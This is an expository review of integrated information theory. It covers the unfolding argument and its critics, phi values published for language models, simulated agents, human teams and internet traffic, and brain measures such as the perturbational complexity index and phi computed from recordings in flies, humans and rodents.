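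Neuromorphic devices, which imitate the brain's parallel organization, are the usual candidates for hardware with higher phi. *The Problem with Phi*, a 2015 critique by Michael Cerullo, reports that Tononi and Koch expected a device with connections and dynamics like the brain's to be conscious, but not an equivalent brain emulation on a von Neumann machine. Ten years later, Marshall and colleagues treat the question as open. They propose programming a neuromorphic platform to imitate a small target system and then comparing the two. They think the platform might have little structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates, or a rich structure that matches. Knowing that a chip is neuromorphic isn't enough to predict the result, because some of these chips run many simulated neurons in turn on a single shared circuit, which reintroduces the bottleneck.

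### The unfolding argument

IIT therefore implies that two systems can behave identically while only one is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues accept this. They compare three small systems with the same input-output behavior. One has a Φ of 21.01, another has a Φ of 3.64, and the third is reducible, with a φs of zero. Critics cite this implication as a reason to reject the theory.

The problem appears even in devices with only two units. In device 1, the first unit copies the second, and the second takes the opposite of the first unit's state. In device 2, the second unit flips at every step, and the first flips whenever the second is on.

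| Step | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both off | Both off |
| 1 | Only the second on | Only the second on |
| 2 | Both on | Only the first on |
| 3 | Only the first on | Both on |
| 4 | Both off | Both off |

Both devices count to four and start again. If each has a lamp that lights at step 3, nobody watching the lamps could tell them apart. In device 1 each unit affects the other, and under the 2023 formula the pair has a φs of 2 ibits. In device 2 the first unit never affects the second, so the pair has a φs of zero. (The revision gives zero to both, because they are deterministic. If each unit errs 5% of the time, device 1 has 1.67 or 0.15, depending on the formula, and device 2 still has zero.)

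Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, construct such counterparts using an algebraic technique called the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. A philosophical zombie acts like a conscious being but has no experience. Hanson and Walker's zombies share the original system's outward behavior and its whole pattern of state changes, as the two counters do once the states are relabeled.

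Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this kind of case into a general objection in 2019, called the unfolding argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or do.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output behavior.
3. The two systems will give the same reports in every experiment.
4. Researchers can't use the internal difference to decide which system is conscious, because the importance of that difference is what they are trying to test.

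They conclude that a theory like IIT is false if the feed-forward system is conscious and untestable if it isn't, because no experiment could show that the system lacks consciousness.

Some defenders of IIT reply that "unfolding" a network is impractical because it requires a fresh copy of the network's units for every time step. For a brain of 86 billion neurons that updates every millisecond, one hour would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ units. But an ordinary computer can do the same job with far fewer units by reusing its circuits, and according to IIT it also lacks the brain's consciousness. The PQRS computer is a small example of the substitution that critics have in mind, so the size of unfolded networks does little to defend the theory.

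Recording the interior units, as He and colleagues propose, doesn't answer the argument either, because the argument's fourth step is about whether φs matters, not which system has it.

Albantakis (2025) offers a more promising reply in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. She objects that the unfolding argument gives no weight to first-person experience. Healthy adults know that they are conscious, so they have a way to validate their own reports that the substituted system would lack. On her view, researchers should test theories on people and then extend the best-supported one to machines.

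This answers the objection that IIT can't be tested, but the inference from humans to machines remains weak. In people, the right functions and the right causal structure occur together, so a result that supports IIT's account of the brain will often fit a functional account too. Albantakis expects the theory that explains more about human experience to prevail. That is a reasonable way to choose between theories, but it gives less certainty about computers than an experiment on computers would.

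Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized the problem in 2020, in what Albantakis calls the substitution argument. A test of a theory compares the experience the theory predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience researchers infer from its reports or behavior. If one can change the workings without changing the reports, some substitution will produce a mismatch, and the theory is false. If the prediction depends strictly on the reports, a mismatch can never occur, so the theory is unfalsifiable.

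The second half of this dilemma is a problem for theories that define consciousness by behavior, so the argument isn't a defense of functionalism. It also gives no reason to assign phi to a program's variables. If the critics are right, phi can't be used to judge consciousness in any system, even where it was calculated correctly.

### What functionalists can say about PQRS

Shanahan objects to IIT's conclusion about computers using variations on a well-known thought experiment, in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond in the same way. The person notices nothing and behaves as before, so it seems strange that consciousness should vanish somewhere along the way.

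Under IIT, the outcome depends on how the engineers do it. If each part takes over one neuron's connections and can itself pass the tests for a unit, the causal structure at the grain of neurons survives, and so does the experience. If the engineers instead route every connection through one central computer, the experience disappears but the person's behavior stays the same, including sincere reports that nothing has changed. Defenders of IIT accept this, and anyone who finds it unbelievable has a reason to doubt strong IIT. That reason rests on intuition, though, and intuitions about what consciousness could survive are not very reliable.

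Chandaria, Shanahan and colleagues point out that the computer and the network in the PQRS study behave the same way but follow different algorithms. Computational functionalism, as they define it, ties consciousness to the algorithm, including its causal organization, and not just to inputs and outputs. So a computational functionalist could agree that the computer lacks PQRS's experience without giving up the theory.

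This narrows what the study proves, but it doesn't end the disagreement. Suppose a programmer replaced the stored table with four rules, one for each unit, and the computer applied them in turn. The algorithm would be much closer to PQRS's, and a functionalist might well accept the new program as equivalent. A proponent of IIT would still reject it for the same reason as before, because one processor would apply all four rules.

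Kanai and Ma (2026) take up this remaining disagreement in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree with IIT that consciousness can't depend on how an observer labels a system's states, and they distinguish several relations that people tend to call simulation. In an external simulation, an observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's. A system *implements* a computation if its physical states follow the computation's transitions for every input, not just in one recorded run. It *intrinsically realizes* the computation if those states are also real causal distinctions within the system.

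An earlier version of Kanai and Ma's theory identified a state by the output it would lead to under every possible series of inputs. This made a feedback network, its unfolded copy and a giant lookup table equivalent. Kanai and Ma now consider this criterion insufficient for consciousness, and their new version also takes into account how each relevant intervention inside the system would affect each relevant internal reading.

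Their main conclusion is that if consciousness depends on intrinsic causal and computational organization, any system that realizes the same organization has the same consciousness-relevant properties, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim that present digital computers meet the condition, but they hold that "it's only a simulation" is not an argument until someone identifies which consciousness-relevant structure is missing.

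There is a good case that the PQRS computer's four data registers are intrinsically realized, since each holds a real physical difference, and setting them produces PQRS's transitions from every starting state. But IIT can identify a difference between the computer and PQRS by intervening outside the registers. Someone can disturb PQRS's connection from P to Q without disturbing its other connections, whereas the computer has no separate connection from P′ to Q′, and disturbing its multiplexer can affect all four registers.

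Whether this difference matters depends on which internal interventions are relevant, and Kanai and Ma leave that to theories of consciousness. If IIT determines which interventions are relevant, the computer fails. It could pass under a theory that considers only how the four registers affect one another, and the experimenter's table for P′, Q′, R′ and S′ would be the right one for that theory.

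## Reading published values for language models, simulated agents and groups

Researchers have calculated phi for language models, simulated agents, teams of people, Wikipedia editors and internet traffic. To interpret such a value within IIT, a reader has to know what the variables were, whether the transition table came from intervention or from recordings, whether the researchers tested the variables as units, whether they compared the system with overlapping systems and other grains, and which measure they used. None of the studies below meets IIT's requirements on all five points. Several don't try to, because they use phi for something other than finding consciousness.

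### Phi from a language model's representations

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. Each layer calculates a list of thousands of numbers, called a representation, for every token. In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) investigated whether phi values calculated from these representations differ between good and bad answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend.

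The answers came from people, not from models. In an earlier study, adults had answered questions about hints, false beliefs, irony and puzzling social situations, and researchers had scored the answers. Li fed the questions and answers to four open models and used this procedure to get a phi value:

1. Replace the representation of each token in the answer with a weighted average of the representations of the question's tokens, giving the most weight to the tokens that match it best.
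2. Use principal component analysis to reduce the thousands of numbers for each token to four components.
3. Set each component to 1 if it is above its own average and to 0 if it is below, which gives 16 possible states.
4. Treat the order of the tokens as time, and build the transition table from the changes between one token's state and the next.
5. Calculate Φ with PyPhi under versions 3.0 and 4.0 of IIT, and average it over the states that occurred.

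Li repeated this for different layers and for selected parts of the questions, such as verbs about mental states, to test whether better answers had higher Φ. Li found no statistically significant sign of "consciousness" in this sense, but reports "intriguing patterns" in permutation tests.

The transition table doesn't describe causes, so this negative result isn't evidence that language models lack consciousness. A layer calculates each token's representation from the output of the layer below, so within a layer, one token's representation has no effect on the next token's. Overwriting the four components at one token would leave the components at the next token unchanged. All 16 rows of a table built by intervention would be identical, and φs would be zero. A high Φ in this study would therefore have come from regularities in the text. Li doesn't claim otherwise, and calls the network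 of components "a hypothetical construct" that isn't the network of any real system.

The choice of test scores is also questionable. According to Li, IIT predicts that better performance goes with higher Φ, but missing a hint doesn't make someone less conscious.

Li warns that an isolated phi value "lacks intrinsic meaning" and is informative only when compared with values obtained in the same way. This is good advice for estimates from recordings, but in IIT, Φ itself is an absolute quantity that a system has regardless of any comparison.

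### Training a model to score highly

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) adapt Li's method to train a model. They reduce the representations of the model's output tokens to a few on-off units and treat each pair of consecutive tokens as a transition. They use the resulting score as a reward, so the model learns to write text that scores highly.

They first tried Φ itself as the reward, but the models performed poorly. Their preferred reward is intrinsic information. For each token, they calculate an effect value and a cause value with essentially the same formulas that IIT 4.0 applies to a system's state. They add the two values, then sum the results over all tokens. They also tried keeping only the larger of the two values, but adding them worked better in training.

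Models trained this way gave answers up to 31% shorter on tasks unlike the training tasks, with similar accuracy when the researchers tuned the settings carefully. On one word problem about pets, a model trained only for accuracy and the model trained with the new reward both answered correctly, but the first used 151 tokens and the second used 42.

Intrinsic information doesn't test whether a system is a single whole, so the reward would favor two independent units as much as two that depend on each other.

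Estimates from short texts are also unreliable. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and gets heads, tails, heads. Counting the transitions gives a table in which heads always leads to tails and tails always leads to heads. The effect value is then

1 × log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 ibit

although a fair coin's true value is 0. The 42-token answer supplies only 41 transitions. With four units, as in Li's study, these would have to fill a table of 16 rows, or fewer than three transitions per row.

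This could partly explain why the reward favors short answers, since a longer text returns to the same states more often and shows that they aren't always followed by the same next state. But adding up the values over all the tokens favors longer texts, because they have more terms.

One token can affect the next here, because the model reads the tokens it has already written before writing another. An experimenter could overwrite a representation inside the model and see how the following text changes. Akbari and colleagues instead count what happened without intervening, so their table doesn't meet IIT's requirements.

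Akbari and colleagues state that the features they measure don't imply that the model is conscious, but elsewhere they attribute its shorter answers to "increased intrinsic information and system-level consciousness". Their evidence doesn't support that explanation, though shorter correct answers are useful whatever the cause.

### Synergy between attention heads

Integrated information decomposition, often written ΦID, is a different measure from IIT's phi despite its name. It starts with how much information a system's present state gives about its next state, then sorts this information by where an observer could find it.

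*DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) explains the method for two variables. Information can be redundant (either variable alone provides it), unique to the first variable, unique to the second, or synergistic (only the two together provide it). These four categories apply to both the present state and the next state, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, called atoms. The amounts in the atoms add up to the total information.

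Two pairs of lamps show the difference between redundancy and synergy. Each pair depends on a hidden source that keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each step. The lamps in the first pair copy the source, so they always match. In the second pair, each lamp blinks at random, but the source determines whether the two match or differ. An observer of the second pair must see both lamps to predict anything, and can then predict with 90% accuracy whether they will match at the next step.

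| | Lamps that copy the source | Lamps that the source makes match or differ |
|---|---|---|
| Total information about the next state | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Redundant now and next | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| Synergistic now and next | 0 | 0.531 bits |
| φs | 0 | 0 |

φs is zero in both cases because switching the lamps by hand has no effect on what they do next. So synergy in a recording can come entirely from something outside the variables. Both pairs would fail IIT's independence check, but integrated information decomposition has no such check and counts any statistical pattern that lasts from one step to the next.

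The amounts also depend on which of several definitions of redundancy researchers use. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues use a common one that takes the smallest of the relevant amounts of information, which can make some atoms negative. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that information that is synergistic in both the current and the next time step is the hardest of the 16 atoms to estimate.

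Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of synergy in language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. Their variables were attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For one model they instead used experts, which are parts of the network that specialize in different inputs. They gave the models prompts from six categories of task and had them write 100 tokens in response to each prompt. At every token they recorded the overall size of each head's output as one number. They then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

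In several families of models, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Saved copies of the model Pythia-1B from different stages of training show that this pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the network's design alone can't explain it.

The researchers also found that switching off the most synergistic heads changed the models' output more than switching off heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered scores the least.

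They also trained only half of a model's heads at a time. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave results about 1.4 standard deviations better than training a random half, and about 5 better than training the redundant half. There were only five runs of each kind. With supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

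These interventions are good evidence that synergistic heads matter for what a model can do. They don't supply a transition table, because nobody set the recorded sizes to each combination of values and observed what followed. Many different outputs have the same size, so setting a head's size to some value would be as ambiguous as setting a principal component. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that synergy is a fundamental property of intelligence, but they don't discuss whether the models have experiences.

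### A simulated agent at two levels

Simulated agents are easier to analyze because their designers know every rule. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that moves left and right beneath falling blocks. It has to catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid blocks 4 or 5 units wide, and it responds correctly to 97.7% of them. Its controller has two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements, A, B and C, which all affect one another.

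The researchers built each hidden element and each motor from 10 to 17 logic gates. Each group of gates is a black box, read at its output gate once every four updates. Including the sensors, the controller has 72 fine-grained elements, 43 of which belong to A, B and C.

Under IIT 3.0, the 43 gates have a Φ of 0.032. Grouped into three black boxes, A, B and C, the same gates have a higher Φ. In both cases, the cut that makes the least difference is to a single connection inside B. At the level of gates, this cut affects only the two gates that the connection joins, but at the level of black boxes it also changes how A and C affect B.

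This is the only one of these studies whose transition table follows IIT's rules throughout. The table comes from the gates' known rules and covers every combination of states, including those that never occur while the agent is running. However, the search for a maximum Φ is incomplete. Adding the sensors or motors always gives a Φ of zero, because influence runs only from the sensors to the hidden elements and from these to the motors. But checking every smaller set and every intermediate level was impractical, and Albantakis and colleagues say that some of these may have a higher Φ. They make claims about the agent's autonomy, meaning how far its controller constrains itself rather than responding to its environment, and don't claim that the system is conscious.

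The higher value also doesn't hold under the current theory. The gates inside each of A, B and C form a feed-forward network with a φs of zero, so the three black boxes don't meet the current conditions on macro units. The 2026 revision reduces the φs of the 43 gates to zero as well, because the gates are deterministic. A redesigned agent with noise and with feedback inside each black box might avoid both problems, but someone would have to calculate its values from the start.

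### Phi for an agent's model of its world

A study of another kind of agent calculates phi for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. In active inference, a framework for modeling perception and action, an agent uses an internal model of its world to predict what it will sense and to choose its actions. Its free energy is low when it senses something to which it had assigned a high probability.

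Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, trained simulated agents to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. Each agent has two wall sensors and can choose among four movements. An agent that touches a wall is stuck until it turns away. Each agent took 50,000 steps, and the researchers calculated phi and free energy every 1,000 steps.

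Agents that learned every part of their model at once ended up repeating a single turn, and their internal states lost all connection to what they sensed. To make the task easier, the researchers used sampling to estimate one part of the model, the link between internal states and sensations, and the agents learned the rest.

Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher integrated information. The relationship was weak for some measures and became stronger as the internal model got larger.

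The units are variables inside the agent's model. Langer and colleagues divide its internal state into several parts and change the learning rules so that the parts are independent of one another, given the previous state and action. The table therefore satisfies IIT's independence assumption, and the researchers can read it directly from the model without recordings or trials. But the table describes the agent's predictions of how its world will change. The computer running the agent stores these probabilities as numbers and looks them up, much as the computer that simulated PQRS stored a table for four units without having their cause-effect structure.

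Langer and colleagues compare four measures: Φ from IIT 3.0, Φ and φs from IIT 4.0, and a simpler measure, Φ_T. To calculate Φ_T, they measure how much information the other units' present states add about each unit's next state, beyond what that unit's own present state and the agent's action already provide, and then sum these amounts over all the units.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. The pair of units that swap states with probability 0.95 has a Φ_T of 1.43 bits. Its φs is 1.67 ibits under the 2023 formula and 0.15 ibits under the revision. If one unit is instead a fair coin and the other copies it with probability 0.95, influence runs in only one direction. Φ_T is then 0.71 bits, but φs is zero. So a positive Φ_T doesn't show that a system is integrated according to IIT.

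### Teams, editors and internet traffic

Other researchers have applied phi to groups, with the members' behavior as the variables. Niizato and colleagues studied schools of fish. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, studied teams of people, Wikipedia editors and computers on the internet. Their 2017 preprint of the same research, under the same title, describes their methods and their views on group consciousness more fully.

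The team data came from 68 groups of four people who worked together on tasks such as brainstorming, memory tests and puzzles. Some groups talked face to face and others used text chat. In the face-to-face groups, each person had a microphone, and software recorded who was talking in each fifth of a second. In the chat groups, each message was one time step, and only its sender counted as active.

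They then calculated phi as

φ = I(whole) − I(part 1) − I(part 2)

Each I is the amount of information that the earlier activity of the group, or of one of its two parts, gives about its later activity. The parts are halves of the group, chosen to be as independent as possible. Phi is high when the group is more predictable from its past than its parts are separately.

Groups with higher phi did better on the tasks as a whole. The correlation was 0.370, so phi accounts for about 14% of the variation in performance. In the preprint, the correlation was 0.401 for the face-to-face groups and 0.352 for the chat groups.

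The Wikipedia study covered 999 articles and compared each article's new quality rating with the phi of its group of editors in the weeks before the rating. Groups that produced better articles tended to have higher phi, but the relationship was weak. The number of editors predicted phi much better than quality did. Quality as a whole was still a significant predictor after the study controlled for the number of editors and edits, but articles with the highest rating did not have significantly higher phi than articles with the lowest.

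For the internet, they sampled one minute of traffic on a major connection about every six months for six years. In each sample, they calculated phi for sets of 100 machines, counting a machine as active when it sent data. After they corrected for a change in the recording equipment, phi rose over time for three of the four ways of choosing the machines. It did not rise significantly when they chose the machines entirely at random. They expected this because randomly chosen machines rarely communicate with each other.

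### What these values show about coordination

The group studies don't meet IIT's requirements, but in ways that matter less for their purpose. In the chat groups, exactly one person is active at each step, so the members' states can't be independent. If each of the four had a 25% chance of being active, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would assign 58% of the total probability to combinations that the coding rules out, such as nobody or two people being active. The states also come from observation, which Engel and Malone present as an advantage because it lets them assess a team without giving it a special test.

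The researchers chose the timing that gave the highest phi. For face-to-face groups, average phi peaked when the researchers compared activity about two seconds apart, roughly the time it takes to hear someone and reply. For the internet, the best time step was a tenth of a second, close to the time data takes to travel between machines. These peaks suggest that the measure detects real interaction. But finding the best delay is not the same as searching for the best units, and the researchers did not compare the groups with their members' brains.

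The subtraction in their formula has an odd consequence. For the lamps that always match, the whole pair's past gives 0.531 bits about its future, and so does each lamp's own past. Phi is therefore

0.531 − 0.531 − 0.531 = −0.531 bits

For the lamps that the source makes match or differ, phi is 0.531 − 0 − 0 = 0.531 bits. So the measure is lower when members all do the same thing, even if they coordinate perfectly, and highest when they do different things that make sense only together. For example, a crew rowing in unison could score below people taking turns in a conversation.

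Engel and Malone treat negative values as theoretically impossible. In the Wikipedia and internet studies, they used a version of phi with the same kind of subtraction. When the program gave an impossible value or none at all, they removed the 5% of members whose activity varied least and tried again until the value was acceptable. They did this in 19.5% of the Wikipedia cases and 67% of the internet cases. They attribute the problem to numerical instability, but some of the rejected values may have been correct results for groups whose members acted alike.

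Within these limits, researchers can use phi to show that group members' activities depend on one another over time, to compare groups recorded in the same way, and perhaps to predict how well a team will do before it finishes its work. Engel and Malone caution that simpler measures might predict performance just as well. A correlation also can't show that closer interaction *causes* better performance, since more capable people may interact differently. Testing that would take an experiment, such as delaying some teams' messages and measuring the effect on both phi and the teams' results.

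None of this requires the group to have experiences. In the preprint, Engel and Malone speculate about group consciousness and note that rising phi is consistent with an internet that is becoming more conscious, but they say their results don't prove that groups can be conscious. IIT's exclusion postulate is an obstacle to group consciousness, because the group's φs would have to be higher than that of each member's brain.

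They object that, under the exclusion postulate, people would suddenly lose consciousness if an online democracy's integration exceeded their own, and they suggest weakening or dropping the postulate. The published version omits these speculations and says only that well-performing groups show a kind of complexity that neuroscientists have proposed as necessary, but not sufficient, for consciousness.

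| Study | Variables | Source of the transition probabilities | Tested as units? | Searched for a maximum over systems and grains? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Four thresholded components of token representations | Recorded order of tokens | No | Not beyond the four components | Φ, IIT 3.0 and 4.0 |
| Akbari and colleagues | Thresholded components of a model's output tokens | Counts of consecutive tokens | No | No | Intrinsic information |
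| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Size of each attention head's or expert's output | No transition table; recorded activity | No | No | Synergy and redundancy from ΦID |
| Albantakis and colleagues | Logic gates, and black boxes made from them | Known rules, covering every state | Only under older rules | Partly | Φ, IIT 3.0 |
| Langer and colleagues | Parts of an agent's model of its world | The agent's learned model | Independence imposed, not tested | No | Φ_T; Φ from IIT 3.0 and 4.0; φs |
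| Engel and Malone | Whether each person or machine is active | Recorded activity | No | Only over time delays or step sizes | Information in the whole minus information in the parts |

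## What has been measured in brains

Nobody has computed φs or Φ for a whole brain. If each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain is treated as either on or off, the number of possible states has about 26 billion digits. For a fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, the number still has about 30,000 digits. The transition table needs a row for each state, and no existing technique can put all the neurons in a brain into a chosen state. Nobody knows whether neurons are the right units, either.

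In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) accept that phi cannot be calculated exactly for realistic systems, because nobody has the table of transition probabilities and the searches would take too long.

A "brain phi" in the literature is therefore a different quantity, usually either an index of the complexity of the brain's response to a stimulus or the output of a phi formula applied to a few recorded signals.

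### The perturbational complexity index

The best-known index is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Marcello Massimini's group introduced in 2013. It works as follows:

1. A coil held against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response. This kind of recording is an electroencephalogram, or EEG. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the responses.
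3. They turn the average response into a grid of 0s and 1s, with a row for each location and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the activity there differs significantly from the activity before the pulse.
4. A compression algorithm reads the grid as one long string and counts how many new pieces it needs to build it.
5. The researchers adjust this count for the size of the grid and the share of 1s in it.

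The fourth step measures how repetitive the pattern is. The algorithm starts a new piece whenever it meets a sequence that it can't copy from what it has already read. The string 0101010101010101 needs only three pieces (0, then 1, then a long copy). The string 0001101001000101 is just as long but needs six (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101).

The adjustment in the last step is

PCI = *c* × log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*)

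Here *c* is the number of pieces, *L* is the number of entries in the grid, and *H* is the entropy of the mix of 0s and 1s, which is 1 when they are equally common. For a large grid, a random pattern scores about 1 and a highly repetitive one scores close to 0.

A response that stays near the coil leaves a compact block of 1s, and one that is the same everywhere gives nearly identical rows. Both compress well, so both score low. A response scores high only if it spreads across the cortex and also differs from place to place. IIT's developers interpret the spread as a sign of integration and the variety as a sign of information.

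Silvia Casarotto and colleagues published the main validation study in 2016. They tested 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, all of whom could say afterwards whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anesthesia, in which people don't respond but later report vivid experiences. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. The researchers had chosen the cutoff to fit these same people, so this result is weaker evidence than the same accuracy in a new group would be.

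They then applied the cutoff to patients who couldn't communicate. It classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious. Minimally conscious patients show some behavioral signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of 43 patients who showed no such signs, 9 also scored above the cutoff. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the test may have been wrong, and there was no independent way to find out which.

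Zaeemzadeh and Tononi call clinical measures such as PCI "crude proxies" for φs, but also the most sensitive and specific test available for consciousness in unresponsive patients. Their assessment is not neutral, because Tononi helped develop both the theory and the measure, but the patient results support using PCI in the clinic.

The results support IIT less strongly because, according to Barrett and colleagues, they arguably fit global neuronal workspace theory just as well. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so one would also expect a response to stay local when consciousness is lost.

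PCI has one advantage over most other measures because it comes from an intervention. But sending a pulse to a patch of cortex is very different from setting units to chosen states. PCI is also calculated without using units, dividing the system into parts or comparing overlapping systems. Nobody knows how to convert between PCI and φs, so a PCI of 0.4 can't be read as a φs of 0.4.

### Running the phi calculation on recordings

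Several groups have applied IIT's own formulas to brain recordings. Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used recordings from fruit flies in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*. Nemirovsky, Popiel and colleagues (2023) used brain scans of people at rest in *An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI*. Onoda (2026) used recordings of individual neurons in mice and rats in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*. NREM sleep is the part of sleep without rapid eye movements, when people report fewer dreams.

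| | Leung and colleagues | Nemirovsky and colleagues | Onoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 13 flies, awake and under isoflurane | 17 people before, during and after propofol sedation | 19 mice and 11 rats, awake and asleep |
| Signal | Voltages from 15 channels across the brain | Blood-oxygen signal from 11 brain networks | Spikes from about 78 neurons per mouse and 42 per rat recording |
| Units in each calculation | 4 channels | 5 regions | 4 groups of neurons |
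| A unit is on when | Its voltage is above its median | Its signal is above its mean | At least one neuron in the group fires |
| Time step | 4 milliseconds | One scan; scans are usually 2–3 seconds apart | 10–100 milliseconds in mice, 20–300 in rats |
| Measure | Φ, IIT 3.0 | Φ, IIT 3.0 | Φ, IIT 4.0 |

The three studies used only four or five units because computing time rises steeply beyond that. Nemirovsky and colleagues estimate that a sixth region would make their calculation more than sixty times longer. All three studies took their transition probabilities from recordings, which can't separate real interaction from a shared influence. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that, by this method, two flies given identical stimulation might look like a single system.

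### Does phi fall when consciousness is lost?

Φ, averaged over all 1,365 ways to choose four of the 15 channels, was significantly lower under anesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies. It fell throughout the brain, including the outer parts, which handle vision and which the researchers had expected to work mainly in a feed-forward way.

The human scans gave a weaker result. Φ clearly followed the level of sedation in only two of the 11 networks, the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks, which support planning and voluntary attention. In the frontoparietal network, Φ was higher during recovery than before the drug. The network with the highest Φ overall controls mouth movements, and its Φ did not track sedation. Nemirovsky and colleagues had too few scans per person, so they joined the recordings of 16 people end to end and repeated this 17 times, leaving out a different person each time.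 Any two of the 17 joined recordings share 15 people, so they are far from independent.

EEG results are mixed as well. Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, gave volunteers different anesthetics in two experiments and averaged a phi estimate over many small random sets of electrodes. They measured how this estimate changed from each person's waking level. When people stopped responding, it fell consistently in both experiments only in the alpha band (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second). It tended to rise and fall with the strength of the brain waves and the connectivity between electrodes.

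Studies that use simpler formulas on brain scans report clearer declines. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026) found that integrated information broke down under a range of anesthetics in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) compared 15 volunteers under propofol with 22 patients with disorders of consciousness and found a loss of integration in both groups. They interpret this loss through a combination of IIT and its main rival, workspace theory, so even a clear decline doesn't favor IIT over workspace theory.

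Phi-type measures often fall when consciousness is lost, but not in every region or frequency band. In *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, Onoda and Akama (2024) found that phi in their brain scans fell as sleep deepened, but only "under limited analysis conditions".

### Integration or something simpler

A fall in Φ can also come from changes that have little to do with integration. In the fly study, Leung and colleagues calculated integrated information for each of the 15 subsets of every four-channel set. The values for single channels distinguished waking from anesthesia about as well as Φ did. A single channel has no parts to integrate, and the researchers suggest that its value may reflect how well the channel's current state predicts its next one. All 15 values together distinguished the two conditions better than Φ within each fly, but not across flies, and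 the single channels were not responsible for the improvement within flies.

In the mice, lower firing rates are a likely reason that Φ was lower in NREM sleep than in waking. Neurons in the visual cortex fired less in NREM sleep, and when Onoda randomly deleted spikes until the rates matched, the difference in Φ was no longer significant. In the rats' frontal cortex, Φ was still lower in NREM sleep after this correction, clearly so compared with REM sleep (when vivid dreams are common) but only marginally compared with waking.

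If Φ tracks consciousness, it should be high during dreams in REM sleep. Φ was high in REM sleep in the rats, but in the mice's visual cortex it was lower in REM sleep than in waking after the correction for firing rates. The mice may not have been having visual dreams, in which case the result doesn't test the prediction.

Nemirovsky et al. and Onoda both found that shuffling the order of the recorded states sharply lowers Φ, so Φ depends on the order of the states as well as how common each one is. The drop doesn't show that the units affect one another, because shuffling also destroys any regularity that comes from a shared source.

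The strongest result in Onoda's study concerns the short silences of NREM sleep, when whole populations of neurons stop firing for about 175 milliseconds at a time. Φ dropped quickly when a silence began and recovered when it ended. IIT predicts this because a silenced network can do little. But the calculation assigns a Φ to each of the 16 possible states, then looks up the value for the state at each moment, so the drop mostly reflects the low Φ assigned to the all-off state.

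### The recorded signals are derived variables

A field potential, such as the voltages in the fly study, is the combined electrical effect of many cells near an electrode. The blood-oxygen signal in a brain scan is even more indirect, because it shows how blood flow responds, over several seconds, to the activity of many neurons. Holding one's breath also changes this signal across much of the brain, because it changes the blood.

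Neither signal meets the criteria for being a unit well. An experimenter who set one region's blood-oxygen signal to "on" and left the other regions alone could not expect the signal to affect them, because neurons cause the effects and the signal changes afterward. Nemirovsky and colleagues tested whether their five regions satisfied IIT's independence assumption and report that the regions did not.

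A less obvious flaw in the fly data is that neighboring channels share an electrode. The probe had 16 electrodes, and each of the 15 channels is the difference between the signals at two adjacent electrodes. The theory does not allow units to share constituents, but by a simple count, 870 of the 1,365 sets of four channels contain at least one neighboring pair. The overlap probably doesn't explain the main result, since Φ in waking flies was slightly higher for channels that were farther apart.

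Onoda argues that field potentials and blood-oxygen signals don't fully meet IIT's requirement for elements and that spikes come closer. That is reasonable, but "at least one of these 20 neurons fired in the last 50 milliseconds" is still a variable derived from spikes. Nobody tested whether such a group of neurons meets IIT's conditions for a macro unit.

Onoda grouped the mouse neurons by cortical layer, then repeated the analysis with random groups. Φ was lower in NREM sleep than in waking with both kinds of grouping. This makes the finding more robust as a description of the recordings, but it also gives some reason to doubt that the calculated Φ is that of the brain's real units. The random groups can't all be those units, since they overlap and IIT permits only one grouping.

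### Proxies and approximations

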